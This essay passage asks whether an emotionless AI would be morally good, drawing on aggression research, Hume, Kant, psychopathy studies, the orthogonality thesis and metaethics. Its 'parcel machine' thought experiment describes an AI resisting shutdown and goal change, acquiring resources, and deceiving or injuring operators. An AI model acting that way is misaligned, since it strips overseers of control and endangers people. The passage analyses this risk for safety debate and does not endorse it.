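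Compared with many other primates, humans have a low tendency toward reactive aggression and a high tendency toward planned aggression, which they share with chimpanzees but not with bonobos. A summary of Wrangham's work from CARTA, a research centre on human origins, adds that planned killing appears to be more common in war than reactive killing. *Honor in the Wild*, an article on violence and honour that draws on Wrangham's explanation, links both tendencies to the evolution of self-control, which helped our ancestors restrain their outbursts and cooperate to execute bullies and cheats. If that is right, the steady temper that people hope for in a machine is part of what made humans so good at organised violence.

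The two kinds of aggression overlap. *Neuropsychological assessment of aggressive offenders* points out that the same person can show both, and that researchers disagree about whether to classify people strictly as one type or the other. *Maladaptive Aggression* associates planned aggression with low emotion and low bodily arousal, but says real acts can be more complicated. For example, a man might calmly spend three weeks preparing to kill someone who humiliated him, but he would never have made the plan if the humiliation had not hurt. Removing emotions would therefore prevent some planned violence too.

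A machine that needed money for its work would have a reason to rob a shopkeeper, even if it felt no greed. A defender of the machine could argue that even the calmest robber acts on greed, which is also a feeling, but the greed matters to the shopkeeper only because it gives the robber a reason to take the money. A machine with no goals would be safe, but it would also never help anyone.

### People who think they are doing right

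In *Evil: Inside Human Violence and Cruelty* (1997), the social psychologist Roy Baumeister identifies four main causes of violence. People hurt others to get something they want, to serve an ideal that seems to justify it, because someone has wounded their inflated opinion of themselves, or, much less often, because they enjoy it. A machine without emotions would presumably have no wounded pride and take no pleasure in cruelty. It could still hurt people for gain or to serve an ideal, because any agent with a goal might find that hurting somebody would help achieve it.

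The anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai give morality a much larger part. In *Virtuous Violence* (2014), they argue that most people who commit violence think it is right, or even a duty. A father beats his son to teach him respect, and a family kills a daughter to restore its honour. "Most" is hard to establish, because Fiske and Rai collected examples from many societies without counting a representative sample, and people often think of a moral excuse only afterwards. Even if the true share is a third, these perpetrators are a problem for anyone who believes that violence comes from a lack of moral motivation, because they are dangerous when they act on moral motivation with wrong moral judgement.

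Many of these cases involve emotions such as shame and outrage, and without those emotions there would probably be fewer honour killings. But an agent can decide that someone deserves to suffer without being angry with them. A machine that wrongly reached such a verdict could carry it out calmly, without pity or exhaustion to give it a reason to stop.

Even in genocide, hatred is not always the main motive. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning studied Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of about 500 mostly middle-aged men. In July 1942 it received orders to kill the Jews of the Polish village of Józefów, except for the men fit for labour. The commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, wept over the order and told the older men they could step out if they did not feel up to it. Only about a dozen accepted at first. Others dropped out once the shooting began, but most of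 those assigned to shoot carried on, and they killed about 1,500 people.

Browning attributed much of this to conformity and obedience. A man who stepped out risked looking weak and left his comrades to do the killing. Careers mattered too. One lieutenant who refused to take part explained that refusing was easier for him because he had a business at home and did not need promotion in the police. Daniel Goldhagen, who studied the same battalion, gave far more weight to hatred of Jews. Browning also accepted that years of propaganda had helped make the killing possible.

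Some of the men's strongest feelings that day pushed them away from murder. Many were horrified, and some were unable to continue. A machine would have no comrades to impress and no career to protect, which are advantages. But a machine built to follow orders would not need pressure from comrades to obey, and it would not feel the horror that made some of the policemen stop.

### What would disappear, and what would not

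Removing emotions would probably end most of the violence that starts when somebody loses their temper, including the many ordinary murders that begin as quarrels. Of the twelve reasons on Slim's list, three would probably disappear almost entirely: revenge, the lust for power, and the panicky shooting of anything that moves. Two more, ethnic cleansing and the division of a population into good people and bad, depend heavily on prejudice. The other seven could all remain: the five strategic reasons, killing by accident, and the sacrifice of some people for a supposedly greater good.

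A machine could also act on a prejudice without feeling any hostility. A targeting system that classed every young man in a district as a fighter would act on much the same view as the troops in Iraq who wanted to treat every noncombatant as an insurgent.

How often a motive leads to violence is also a poor guide to how many people die from it. Someone who kills in anger usually kills only one or two people. Deporting a people or starving a province takes timetables, budgets and months or years of steady work. Removing the violence people commit in anger would therefore probably leave the kind that has killed the most people.

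### Harm as a means to a goal

A machine could also have reasons to harm people that have little to do with human history. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set them out in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom developed them in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). They argue that agents with very different final goals would share many intermediate goals, an idea known as instrumental convergence.

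Suppose engineers build a very capable machine that has no emotions and whose only final goal is to deliver as many parcels on time as it can over the next ten years. It chooses between plans by predicting how many parcels each would deliver on time.

1. If its operators switch it off, it predicts that fewer parcels will arrive on time. Plans in which it keeps running therefore score higher.
2. With more lorries, money and computing power it could deliver more parcels, so plans that acquire these things score higher too.
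3. If the operators changed its goal to saving fuel, it would deliver fewer parcels in future. Plans that prevent the change score higher for that reason.
4. Anyone who intends to switch it off, change its goal or use the lorries for something else appears in its predictions as a cause of late parcels. A plan to deceive or injure that person may score highest of all.

The first three steps hardly change if the goal involves chess games or cancer research instead of parcels. Clark stresses in *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley* that the machine needs only a goal and the competence to pursue it, not consciousness or a desire for domination.

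The fourth step depends on the numbers. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the operators will switch the machine off, which would mean 100,000 fewer parcels. The expected loss is 10,000 parcels, so a plan to stop the operators is worthwhile only if it would lose fewer than that, including the expected loss from their finding out and responding. A weak machine would probably do better by cooperating. A stronger one might be able to deceive the operators and lose almost no parcels, and deception would then serve the same goal better. So the peace that Rafizadeh expects from an efficient machine would depend on how much its victims could resist, and their suffering would count only if somebody had made it part of the goal.

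### Is the drive to dominate only an animal trait?

The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador think people with such fears confuse intelligence with the drives that accompany it in humans. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), they argue that our ancestors evolved drives to survive and to dominate because both helped them reproduce. Intelligence evolved in the same animals and served those drives, but it didn't create them. Artificial intelligence has not been through natural selection, so it has no reason to want power unless people build that in.

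They are probably right that a machine need not value power for its own sake, which is a useful correction to stories about robots that long to rule the world. But the parcel machine doesn't either. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, made this point in a 2019 public exchange with LeCun and Zador, using the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if somebody has switched it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even without an instinct for survival.

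LeCun answered that competent designers would add safeguards to the machine's objective, and add more whenever they discovered a new kind of bad behaviour. That may well work, at least for problems that appear early enough to correct. But the machine would then be safe because its designers had deliberately shaped its values, so it would not be safe by default.

Some philosophers doubt the argument that machines would be dangerous because they would share certain intermediate goals. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, to ask what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were random. He found that it would favour choices that leave less to chance, protect its present desires and leave it more options later. Protecting present desires was on Bostrom's list, but Gallow found no general tendency toward the other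 items, which include self-preservation, self-improvement and gathering resources.

An agent may prefer more options when, for example, it chooses between a corridor that leads to one room and a corridor that leads to three. If its tastes are random and it can inspect the rooms before choosing one, it will usually do better with three, because the room it likes best is more likely to be among them. A machine that is switched off has few options left, so this preference could give it some reason to keep running. Gallow concludes that the tendencies he found support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe only weakly at best.

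Several researchers have published mathematical results suggesting that agents with many different goals would tend to seek power. In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), David Thorstad argues that these results fall well short of showing that real AI systems would try to take control from humanity. An agent may find power useful and still not pursue it very far. A shopkeeper who could sell more with a bigger shop may still not burn down the one next door to make room, because she thinks the extra sales aren't worth the risk or because she cares about her neighbour.

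Both criticisms seem sound, and they are good reasons not to treat a violent machine as inevitable, but they give less support to the idea of a morally superior one. Lacking anger would not give a machine the shopkeeper's concern for her neighbour. A useful machine will not have random desires either. A company that trains one to run a port for ten years will reward it for keeping the cranes moving and securing enough fuel. Whether the machine also gives any weight to the dockers' safety will depend on what else the company trains it to do.

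## Can an agent without feelings be moral?

A company could train the machine that runs its port to protect the dockers, and the machine might do this well without feeling anything for them. Some people would call the machine moral, while others would call it only safe. This dispute goes back at least to the eighteenth century, when David Hume argued that morality rests on feeling and Immanuel Kant argued that it rests on reason. Many later philosophers have started from one view or the other.

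### Hume and Kant

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume asks readers to examine a deliberate murder and find what makes it wrong. Reason can establish who did it, how and why, but he thinks they will find the wrongness only when they look into themselves and notice a feeling of disapproval. He also argues that moral beliefs can't come from reason alone, because they influence what people do and reason alone never moves anyone to act. For example, a traveller can work out which road leads to the harbour, but he sets off only if he wants to get there.

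On this view, a machine without feelings could learn which acts people condemn, just as a colour-blind greengrocer can learn which tomatoes his customers call red. It might predict people's verdicts better than they could themselves. But it would describe other people's moral judgements without making any of its own, and its reasoning would serve whatever goal it already had. Hume thought people should reflect calmly and take a more general point of view, to correct for their stronger feelings towards those close to them. The machine might be very good at this kind of reflection, but it would lack the feelings that the reflection is meant to correct.

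Kant thought reason could show people their duty and move them to do it, even without sympathy. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he tells us to act only on principles that we could will everyone to act on. Suppose a man who needs money considers borrowing it by promising to repay it, knowing he never will. If everybody in need made such promises, nobody would believe them, and his plan would no longer work. He can discover that the promise is wrong without feeling sorry for the lender. Kant also describes a man whose own grief has extinguished his sympathy for others, but who still helps them because it is his duty. Kant thinks the man's help then has real moral worth for the first time.

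Kant's idea of a "holy will", a perfectly rational being that has no temptations and therefore always does right, seems to leave room for a moral machine without feelings. But reason, for Kant, includes the ability to test one's own goals and give up the ones that fail, not just skill at reaching them. The parcel-delivery machine reasons very well about lorries but doesn't test whether everyone could act as it does, so Kant would have no grounds for calling it moral. He also thought that human beings need some feeling. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he wrote that a person with no moral feeling at all would be morally dead, and that we should not avoid sickrooms and debtors' prisons to spare ourselves painful sympathy, because sympathy helps us do our duty.

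### What psychopaths know

Nobody can test a person who has no feelings, but psychologists have studied people who lack some of the feelings that seem most important to morality. People with psychopathy have shallow emotions and little empathy or guilt. Clinicians diagnose them by scoring interviews and records against a checklist. If Hume is correct, they should have trouble telling right from wrong as well as doing what is right.

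In 1995, the psychologist James Blair gave ten psychopathic and ten other offenders a test, first used with children, of whether people distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Levy (2014) explains in *Psychopaths and blame* that children as young as three will say that talking in class is acceptable if the teacher allows it, but that pulling someone's hair is wrong whatever the teacher says. Blair's psychopaths largely failed to make this distinction, and they were less likely than the other offenders to mention the victim's welfare when explaining why an act was wrong. He thought that most children learn to dread causing harm because other people's distress upsets them. A child who doesn't react to distress would learn "don't hit" and "don't talk in class" as the same kind of rule.

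However, the psychopaths tended to condemn everything, mistakenly including breaches of convention, as wrong whatever anyone in authority said. Blair suspected that they were trying to look reformed, which is plausible for prisoners who hope to be released. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, made this strategy useless by forcing participants to choose which acts were moral wrongs and which were only breaches of convention. They tested 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did, but IQ and some individual features of psychopathy did. Aharoni and colleagues concluded only that there isn't enough evidence to say psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong. The prisoners might also have answered correctly by knowing what other people consider wrong, without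 agreeing.

Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) made a bolder claim in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*. They gave 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders at a Dutch forensic hospital, and to 35 healthy men. In seven dilemmas the harm was impersonal, such as flipping a switch to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. In the other fourteen it was personal, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. All three groups accepted impersonal harms more readily than personal ones, with no significant difference between the groups. The psychopaths did seem to have weaker emotions. A stressful task raised the stress hormone cortisol in the other two groups, but not significantly in theirs.

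Cima's study does not fully support its title. The sample of fourteen psychopaths was small, and in four of the eleven personal dilemmas where the harm would benefit other people, they favoured it noticeably more often than the other groups. The researchers also asked "Would you do it?", which is about choice rather than moral judgement. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, asked separately whether people would do the act and whether it was acceptable. Strong psychopathic traits affected what people said they would do but not what they judged to be right. This is better evidence that moral judgement can survive when concern is weak, although it conflicts with Cima's finding that psychopaths would choose much as other people do.

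Other studies have found gaps in what psychopaths understand. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (Cardinale and Marsh, 2015) reports three studies in which psychopathy hardly affected people's judgements about hurting someone physically, but impaired their judgements about frightening someone. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that 20 psychopathic criminals were more lenient than 25 others towards people who had harmed somebody by accident, perhaps because the victim's injury troubled them less. But when Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016) pooled the earlier research in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, they found that psychopathy was only weakly related to moral judgement.

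Psychopaths therefore seem to know most of what other people think is wrong, except in some cases that depend on how the victim feels. A language model could acquire the same knowledge from text, and it might even get some of those cases right, because its training text includes so many descriptions of frightened people. *Wouldn't AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, a website about the dangers of AI, compares such a machine to a sociopath, who can listen to any number of ethics lectures without becoming a better person. The comparison is a fair warning that an agent can know what is right without caring about it, but it doesn't show that a machine would behave like a psychopath. Psychopaths are often impulsive, and they want things a machine need not want, such as money and status.

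### When people lose their social emotions

Brain injuries provide a different kind of evidence, because they can weaken emotions in adults who used to have them. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, is important for compassion, shame and guilt. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) compared six patients who had damage to both sides of this region with twelve who had damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve healthy people. The six had greatly reduced empathy, embarrassment and guilt, but their intelligence was generally intact.

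Participants answered yes or no to 50 scenarios. The six patients gave normal answers to the 18 scenarios that involved no moral question and the 11 that involved impersonal harm. Their answers differed in only some of the 21 scenarios about personal harm. All six, like nearly everyone else, said no to abandoning a baby because caring for it was a burden. But they were more likely than the other participants to approve of smothering a baby to save a number of people. Across the 13 hard cases of this kind, their odds of saying yes were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the other patients.

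Koenigs and colleagues think that most people feel a strong aversion to smothering a baby, which competes with the reasoning that it would save more lives. The six patients felt little of this aversion, so they may have fallen back on rules they still knew, including the rule that saving more lives is better. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found the opposite pattern in patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory. These patients were unusually reluctant to harm one person to save others, and skin measurements showed unusually strong emotional arousal.

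Both results suggest that emotions influence verdicts in hard cases, but neither shows which verdicts are correct. Utilitarians, who think the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, would say that the six patients were often right and everybody else was squeamish. A defender of the machine could therefore count its lack of feelings in its favour. But a person might say yes either because he cares a great deal about the people he would save or because he doesn't much mind killing the baby. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research with a statistical model that separates such explanations, reports that people high in psychopathy are reliably less sensitive to moral norms. In some studies they were also less sensitive to consequences, which are what utilitarians use to judge an act.

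The six patients had also learned right from wrong before their injuries, when their emotions were normal. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. Both behaved badly from childhood, and unlike most people injured as adults, they also reasoned poorly about moral questions. Two cases can't settle much, but they suggest that feelings may matter more for learning morality than for applying it. A machine that never had feelings would have to learn morality some other way, perhaps from what people with feelings have written.

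### Conscience without easy empathy

The philosopher Jeanette Kennett thinks autistic people show that Hume's account of morality is wrong. In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), she points out that philosophers often blame the psychopath's indifference to morality on a lack of empathy. Many autistic people also have difficulties with empathy, but they are not indifferent. Some work out explicitly how they ought to treat others and are more conscientious about it than the people around them. Kennett concludes that a lack of empathy is not the psychopath's main problem. She thinks a moral agent needs to care about having good reasons for what it does, which is close to Kant's view.

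Her examples are good evidence that a person can be decent without being quick to read other people's feelings, but weaker evidence that a person could be decent without any feelings for others. Blair (2005), reviewing research on different kinds of empathy, argues that autistic people have difficulty working out what others are thinking and mirroring their movements and expressions, but that it is less clear whether they have difficulty responding emotionally to others. People with psychopathy have the reverse problem. An autistic man may fail to notice that his sister is upset but be very sorry once she tells him. He needs only the information, because he already has the concern that a machine without feelings would lack.

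Even an autistic person who relied entirely on principles would presumably feel something about them, such as unease at an unfair decision. Kennett's argument therefore makes a Kantian machine easier to imagine but doesn't provide an example of one.

### Some feelings make us worse

There is also a good case that certain feelings get in the way of morality. In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom criticises empathy, by which he means feeling what one believes another person feels. He compares it to a spotlight, because it picks out one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. People tend to empathise with those nearby or similar to themselves, and they can't feel a thousand times worse about a thousand deaths than about one.

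Bloom cites an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues about a ten-year-old girl called Sheri Summers, who had a fatal illness and was on a waiting list for treatment. Participants could move her ahead of children with a stronger claim. Those whom the researchers had asked to imagine Sheri's feelings were much more likely to do so, which was unfair to the children they had not heard about.

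In a 2011 article also called *Against Empathy*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz argues that people don't need empathy to recognise that an act is wrong, since they can condemn tax evasion without picturing any particular victim. He also thinks empathy is a weak motive, because people who feel sorry for a stranger often do nothing if helping would require much sacrifice. In his view, anger at injustice does more good.

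These arguments count in the machine's favour. When deciding who gets the next kidney, a hospital might sensibly prefer a system that feels nothing for Sheri. But neither Bloom nor Prinz wants to get rid of feelings in general. Bloom recommends compassion guided by reason, which still requires somebody to care whether the other children live. Prinz believes that moral judgements are made of emotions such as anger and guilt, so he would deny that a machine without emotions made any moral judgements.

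Sharing someone's pain is different from caring whether they are in pain. A surgeon who felt every cut could not operate well, but most patients hope for one who cares whether they survive. Anger and fear are also distinct from concern for others, and people can lose that concern while still getting angry. As Koenigs and colleagues note, patients with ventromedial damage can still become irritable and angry when provoked. In another experiment, such patients were unusually likely to reject unfair offers of money, apparently out of frustration. Their injuries had weakened compassion and guilt but left anger in place, which is the opposite of what people hope for in a machine. A machine with no feelings would lack both anger and concern.

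### Can a machine reason its way to sympathy?

Dietrich accepts most of this, even though he expects machines to be morally superior to us. He says Kant can be read as claiming that a machine with human-level intelligence would also be moral, but he rejects that idea because so many intelligent people are evil. He therefore wants engineers to add sympathy, by which he means concern for others, and he thinks this would be easier than it sounds.

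His plan relies on the harder step in moral growth, from "I matter, and other people are like me" to "they matter too". He calls this step the Copernican turn, after Copernicus, who argued that the Earth was not the centre of the universe, and claims it produces sympathy.

He is inconsistent about where the sympathy comes from. Early in his paper he says that it is part of the turn, and that Kant was wrong to think intellect alone was enough. A machine would then need some sympathy before it could make the turn, and he has not explained how it would get any. Later he says that the turn produces the sympathy, which would mean that the machine had reasoned its way to concern for others, and that is roughly the view he rejected.

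The reasoning also has a gap, because someone can accept that another person matters to herself without concluding that she should matter to him. A con man knows that the widow he is robbing cares about her savings just as he cares about his own, and he uses this knowledge to frighten her into moving them. People who do draw the conclusion usually already care about some others, and the argument helps them extend that concern, as when a child who loves her own dog starts to worry about the dog next door.

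A machine might not accept the first premise. The parcel machine protects itself only because it is useful for delivering parcels. If it reasoned that people are like itself, it could conclude that they too matter only as long as they are useful for delivering parcels. Dietrich might reply that his machine would be conscious, so its own pain and joy would matter to it. He says that humans are conscious machines, and infers that any machine with human-level intelligence would almost certainly be conscious too. But that conclusion does not follow, just as birds having feathers does not mean that aeroplanes need them to fly. Human intelligence may come with consciousness because of how evolution built our brains, and engineers may build an intelligent machine differently.

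Hinton's proposal to give AI something like maternal instincts starts from the same worry that intelligence alone will not make a machine care. In a 2025 talk, he said that a mother and her baby were the only example he knew of a more intelligent being under the control of a less intelligent one. According to Rafizadeh, the aim is for AI to value human well-being as a mother values her child. Nobody would need to build this in if care came by default. It is also unclear which parts of maternal care to copy, because mothers usually put their own children ahead of other people's, and a good mother often overrules her child. An AI that cared about us in that way might not let us make our own decisions.

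### Does a moral agent have to feel anything?

The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues in *Moral zombies* (2021) that a machine without feelings would not be a moral agent, even if it behaved well and seemed to care. She compares algorithms to the zombies of philosophical thought experiments, which act exactly like people but have no experiences. In her view, nobody can understand what it means to hurt someone without knowing what pain is like. She also argues that an entity that can't feel has no wishes of its own to act on, and can't take responsibility for its actions because it would feel neither remorse nor punishment.

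Véliz seems largely right about blame. If the port machine crushed a docker, an apology from it would give his family little satisfaction, and they would want to know who built it and who decided to use it. Véliz is less convincing about understanding. A doctor who has never had a kidney stone can know that the pain is terrible and treat it well, although she has at least felt other pains.

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argue in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) that an artificial agent can be a source of moral good and evil without having feelings or a mind, if it interacts with its surroundings, acts without constant direction and can change how it behaves. People can then assess what it does, and correct it or switch it off, without holding it responsible as they would a person. Véliz uses "agent" in a different sense, because she wants to know whom we can blame, so the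 two positions are easier to combine than they look. A machine without feelings might deserve no credit for its conduct and still behave better than we do.

The dockers would have good reason to prefer a machine that always stopped the crane in time over a kind foreman who was sometimes tired. But they might want the foreman back if something unexpected happened, such as a child wandering onto the quay. A foreman who cares about people doesn't need a rule about children to protect her, whereas the machine would protect her only if its training had given it a goal or a rule that covered her.

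## Does knowing what is right lead an agent to do it?

In Plato's dialogue *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that nobody does wrong knowingly, so anyone who acts badly must be ignorant of something. If he was right, a machine with complete knowledge could not act badly. A port machine, for example, could not know that it ought to protect a child on the quay and still lower a container on to her.

### Socrates: wrongdoing as ignorance

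Most people, Socrates says (352), have a low opinion of knowledge. They believe a man can know that something is bad and do it anyway because anger, fear or pleasure gets the better of him, as if knowledge were a slave that the passions drag about. His argument against them goes like this:

1. When people call a pleasure bad, such as heavy drinking, they mean that it brings greater pain later or costs them greater pleasures. So "good" means pleasant on balance, and "bad" means painful on balance.
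2. Someone who says he did a bad thing because pleasure overcame him is therefore saying that he did a bad thing because good overcame him.
3. This can only mean that he accepted a larger amount of bad in return for a smaller amount of good.
4. Nobody who saw the amounts correctly would accept that bargain. He must have misjudged them, probably because near pleasures look bigger than distant ones, as near objects do.
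5. What people call being overcome by pleasure is therefore ignorance, and the cure is a skill of measurement that corrects for distance.

By 358 everyone present agrees that nobody willingly goes towards what he believes to be bad.

Scholars disagree about whether Socrates believed that pleasure was the only good or only borrowed the idea from his audience. This matters because the second and third steps work only if a person measures every option by the same good. A woman torn between another drink and a promise to her sister may not be comparing two amounts of the same thing.

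The argument is also about what is good for the person who acts. Someone who measured perfectly would never give up a large benefit for a small one, but he might still rob his neighbour if the robbery benefited him. In other dialogues, such as the *Gorgias*, Socrates argues that injustice always harms the person who commits it. Without that claim, the *Protagoras* shows at most that knowledge would make us prudent.

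The parcel machine fits his account better than any human does. It measures the value of everything in parcels, isn't misled by how near something is, and never knowingly accepts fewer parcels when it could have more. By its own measure, it never knowingly does anything bad, but it might still injure its operators.

### Aristotle: weakness of will

In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle objects that Socrates' view plainly conflicts with how people behave. People often act against what they know is right, a failing he calls *akrasia*, usually translated as "weakness of will".

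Aristotle explains how people can act against what they know by separating having knowledge from using it. A drunk man can recite the verses of the philosopher Empedocles without taking in what they mean, and a new student can repeat the sentences of a science before he understands them. Someone who has given up sweets may say "I shouldn't eat this" in much the same way, while his appetite stops him from applying the rule to the cake in front of him. Aristotle ends up nearer to Socrates than he began, since he allows that appetite does not overpower knowledge in the fullest sense. But unlike Socrates, he thinks the person needs to recover the use of his knowledge, as a drunk man does by sobering up, rather than to be taught more.

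A defender of the machine could argue that without appetites it would never be drunk or tempted, so it would presumably always use what it knew. This would be an advantage if its goal were to treat hospital patients fairly, because it would still do so at the end of a long night.

However, weakness of will is a failing of people who already want to do right. Aristotle contrasts the weak-willed person, who regrets what he does, with the self-indulgent person, who has chosen his way of life and regrets nothing. More self-control would improve the weak-willed person, but it would make the self-indulgent person more effective at pursuing what he has chosen. In Book VI, Aristotle describes cleverness as the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set, and says it is admirable if the goal is noble and mere villainy if the goal is bad.

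### The orthogonality thesis

Aristotle's cleverness is close to what Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, means by intelligence, which is roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that "more or less any level of intelligence", in this sense, "could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal."

A highly intelligent machine could therefore have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on an island or, in Bostrom's best-known example, of making as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom says "more or less" because there are a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

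Bostrom's argument depends on his definition of intelligence as skill at working out how to achieve goals. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom can agree, because the man could still be excellent at arranging for all his pain to fall on Tuesdays. Similarly, a truly rational machine might see that paperclips are not worth killing for, but a machine could plan well enough to kill people without being rational in that sense.

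The thesis is also easy to overstate. It is a claim about which combinations are possible, not a claim that all of them are equally likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a forum post, complains that readers confuse the two. It suggests that Stuart Armstrong, who defended a version of the thesis, meant only that very few pairings of high intelligence and motivation are impossible, though his words more naturally suggest that a very intelligent agent is almost equally likely to have any set of motivations.

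The first claim is much weaker. It would still be true if intelligence and good values went together in nearly every machine anyone builds, just as some tall people are light although height and weight usually go together. Bostrom adds that the thesis doesn't mean designers could easily give a machine any goal they wanted. If he is right, complete knowledge would not make every possible machine good, so the strongest reading of "by default" is false. But the thesis is no basis for predicting whether a language model that has just finished pretraining would be good.

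Hume's view that belief alone never moves anyone to act would support Bostrom's thesis, but Bostrom says the thesis doesn't depend on it. He argues that even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, a strong enough desire for something else could override them. A machine might also become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. One contributor to *Superintelligence 9*, an online discussion of Bostrom's work, is inclined to accept a version of the idea that moral beliefs motivate, but concedes that the second argument is harder to refute.

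### Would moral truth move a machine?

The mathematician Olle Häggström has set out what would have to be true for moral knowledge to make a superintelligence good. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, examined moral realism as a possible weakness in Bostrom's theory. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, gave the necessary combination of claims a name, the "Moral Realism Tall Order". It has three parts:

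1. Moral realism is true, so there are moral truths to find.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what those truths are.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them is compelled to act on them.

If all three hold, a superintelligent paperclip maker would discover that turning people into paperclips is wrong, and would stop. The first two raise a large question of their own, whether a fully informed agent would arrive at one correct morality. Häggström is sceptical that all three are true, but he gives the combination some chance, so he thinks that possibility lowers the risk from superintelligence without removing it.

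The third part is a strong form of motivational internalism, the view that whoever sincerely judges an act right is necessarily motivated, at least somewhat, to do it. Externalists think a person can sincerely judge that he ought to help and have no motivation to do so, because the motivation comes from a separate desire, such as wanting to be a good person. Even internalists usually claim less than Häggström's argument needs. A man may sincerely judge that he ought to give away half his salary, feel slightly motivated to do it, and buy a car instead. Similarly, a machine's powerful final goal might always outweigh a slight motivation to do right.

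A superintelligence that did act on moral truth might still not be good for us. Häggström discusses a possibility that Bostrom raised in *Superintelligence* (2014). If the one true morality requires creating as much pleasure as possible, the machine should rearrange all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are not very efficient at this, so it would kill us. On that view of morality, the machine would be morally superior to us, but probably not in the way people hope. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which humanity keeps the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe is used to produce pleasure.

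### Dung's reply

Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), thinks the argument has a flaw even if every philosophical claim in it is true. He accepts that the claims are respectable, and cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers. These are the answers of the specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is:

| Question | Accept or lean towards | Reject, or lean towards the rival view | Other |
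|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism (rival: anti-realism) | 65.35% | 25.88% | 11.40% |
| Moral internalism (rival: externalism) | 41.18% | 44.80% | 16.74% |

If the two views were unrelated, about 27% of these specialists would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the real share is probably lower. The survey did not cover moral scepticism, the view that nobody can know moral truths, but Dung says it plays only a minor role in current debates.

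He then grants the strong version of internalism and argues that it still would not make a machine safe. A professor of moral philosophy might write excellent papers on our duties to strangers and give her friends wise advice, but never feel the slightest inclination to do what she says people ought to do. Philosophers call such a person an amoralist, and some think people with psychopathy are real examples. Internalists usually accept that this professor could exist, but deny that she sincerely judges that she ought to help strangers. Perhaps when she calls something "wrong" she only means that other people call it wrong.

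Dung concludes that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about what anyone will do. A superintelligence could announce that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Dung finds it "not comforting" that internalism would then imply only that the announcement was not a sincere moral judgement.

Suppose a village decides that a promise is only real if it is kept. Nobody there will ever break a real promise, but neighbours will be no more likely to repay their loans. Dung seems right that the simple argument from internalism has the same flaw.

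His reply implies, though, that if the machine's moral judgements are not genuine, it doesn't know what is right in the internalist's sense, however well it writes about ethics. Bostrom's expectation that a superintelligence could easily surpass us in moral thinking would then be true only of its writing. Häggström's conclusion also still follows if every sufficiently intelligent agent is bound to acquire *genuine* moral knowledge, which Dung has to deny. The disagreement is then about whether intelligence brings genuine moral judgement with it, rather than about internalism.

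An internalist could try to settle that by definition, arguing that a superintelligence outperforms us in practically every field, that judging what is right is a field, and that a machine that can't do it is therefore not a superintelligence. But a machine that outdid us at engineering, persuasion and war without making genuine moral judgements would be just as hard to stop, whatever we called it. Bostrom similarly allows that an agent might reason perfectly about means and ends but lack some faculty it needs to fully understand moral facts.

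Philosophers such as John McDowell offer a better answer. In "Virtue and Reason" (1979), McDowell argued that a kind person sees a situation differently than an unkind person does. If she notices that a guest at her party is shy and miserable, she sees this as a reason to go over and talk to him. On this view, someone who notices the same guest and sees no reason to do anything has failed to understand something about his misery. A machine without concern for people would then have a gap in its knowledge of the world, so complete knowledge would have to include concern.

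This is probably the best case an internalist can make, but it leaves open whether the missing understanding would ever affect the machine's performance. The con man understood the widow's fears well enough to rob her. If a machine can predict people and achieve its goals just as well without the missing understanding, then training it to do those things better will not supply that understanding. The internalist needs to identify a task, other than acting morally, that an unconcerned machine would necessarily fail.

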